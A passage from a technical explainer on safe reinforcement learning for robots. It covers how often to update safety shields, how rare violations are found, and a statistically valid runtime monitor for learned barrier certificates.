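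The policy can also change faster than the filter. If the filter updates every 1,000 episodes and a policy enters the gap in 5 percent of them, about 50 violations occur before the filter can respond. Updating more often doesn't always help, as the adaptive shielding experiments show. The table gives the final policy's reward and its share of unsafe episodes, averaged over 100 training runs:

| Episodes between updates | Aircraft | Predator | Gravity well |
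|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 14.94 (12.9%) | −10.74 (9.7%) | −2.32 (0.0%) |
| 1,000 | 14.89 (8.3%) | 5.27 (4.5%) | 8.27 (3.9%) |
| 2,000 | 14.72 (7.0%) | 6.06 (4.0%) | 12.92 (8.2%) |

In the first two tasks, where the agent had to avoid another aircraft or get around a predator, frequent updates made the final policy less safe, possibly because early shields relied on little data and confined the agent to routes it had already tried. Near the gravity well, frequent updates prevented all crashes, but the agent earned hardly any reward. Each update also changes the environment the policy experiences. In three of the five tasks, reward dropped after an update and recovered as the policy adapted. Freezing the filter until the policy has finished training avoids this problem, but every round then requires a full training run.

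Violations can also be too rare to label. If one occurs in every million runs of 20 seconds, one robot needs almost two years of continuous running to have a 95 percent chance of producing one. Training leads the policy to errors that increase reward, but not to errors that depend on rare conditions, such as ice on a road that is almost always dry. To find those errors, the designer has to create the conditions in simulation or rely on near misses.

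### Testing a barrier while it is in use

Once a robot is in use, its operator needs to know when to start another round of retraining. Yu and colleagues' monitor flags every step that breaks the barrier condition, which suits a deterministic system. In a system with random disturbances, a valid barrier's value can still worsen on many individual steps. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such steps add up to evidence that the barrier is invalid.

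Their barrier function $B$ has the opposite sign convention from the barriers discussed earlier. It is never negative, it is at least 1 in the failure set, and its expected value must not rise from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, the probability that a run starting in $x_0$ ever fails is at most $B(x_0)$. The monitor measures the change $\delta_t = B(x_t) - B(x_{t-1})$ at each step and computes

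$$M_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t}(1+\lambda_s\,\delta_s)$$

where the weight $\lambda_s \ge 0$ depends only on what happened before step $s$, and is small enough that no factor is negative.

$M_t$ behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 dollar and bets that the barrier will rise. If the barrier is valid, the odds are never in the gambler's favor, so the probability of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. The monitor raises an alarm when $M_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$, so the probability of a false alarm in an episode is at most $\alpha$, however long the episode lasts and whenever the operator checks. Running a separate test with a 5 percent error rate at each of 200 independent steps would almost certainly raise a false alarm.

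For example, suppose $\alpha$ is 5 percent, $\lambda$ is 10, and $B$ never falls by more than 0.1 in one step. If $B$ rises by 0.02 at every step, each factor is 1.2, and the alarm sounds after 17 steps. By then, $B$ has risen by only 0.34, which may leave time to intervene. If $B$ instead alternates between rising and falling by 0.02, $M_t$ shrinks by 4 percent every two steps, and ordinary noise doesn't build up into an alarm.

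Cao and colleagues choose the weight based on earlier changes in the same episode. They also let the operator vary the threshold over an episode of known length. A stricter threshold early on preserves the false-alarm guarantee, while a looser one detects problems sooner but can raise more false alarms. They tested the monitor on a robot policy that acts on images and language instructions, with a preset intervention after an alarm. Together, the monitor and intervention reduced the number of unsafe runs and added an average of 0.43 milliseconds per step.

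An alarm is evidence that the barrier's condition has failed on this run, but it doesn't mean a violation will follow. A run without an alarm doesn't show that the barrier is valid, because the monitor checks only the states the system visits. The monitor can also miss a sudden error. In the example, a single step that raises $B$ by 0.5 multiplies $M_t$ by 6, which is not enough for an alarm if $M_t$ was near 1. A policy that has learned to take one action that the filter wrongly accepts could therefore make a violation certain before the monitor raises an alarm.

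The operator can add the runs that triggered alarms to the training data and resume the loop. Cao and colleagues point out that in a stochastic environment, repeated testing and retraining on counterexamples cannot guarantee that the new barrier is valid everywhere, so the monitor has to keep running after every repair.
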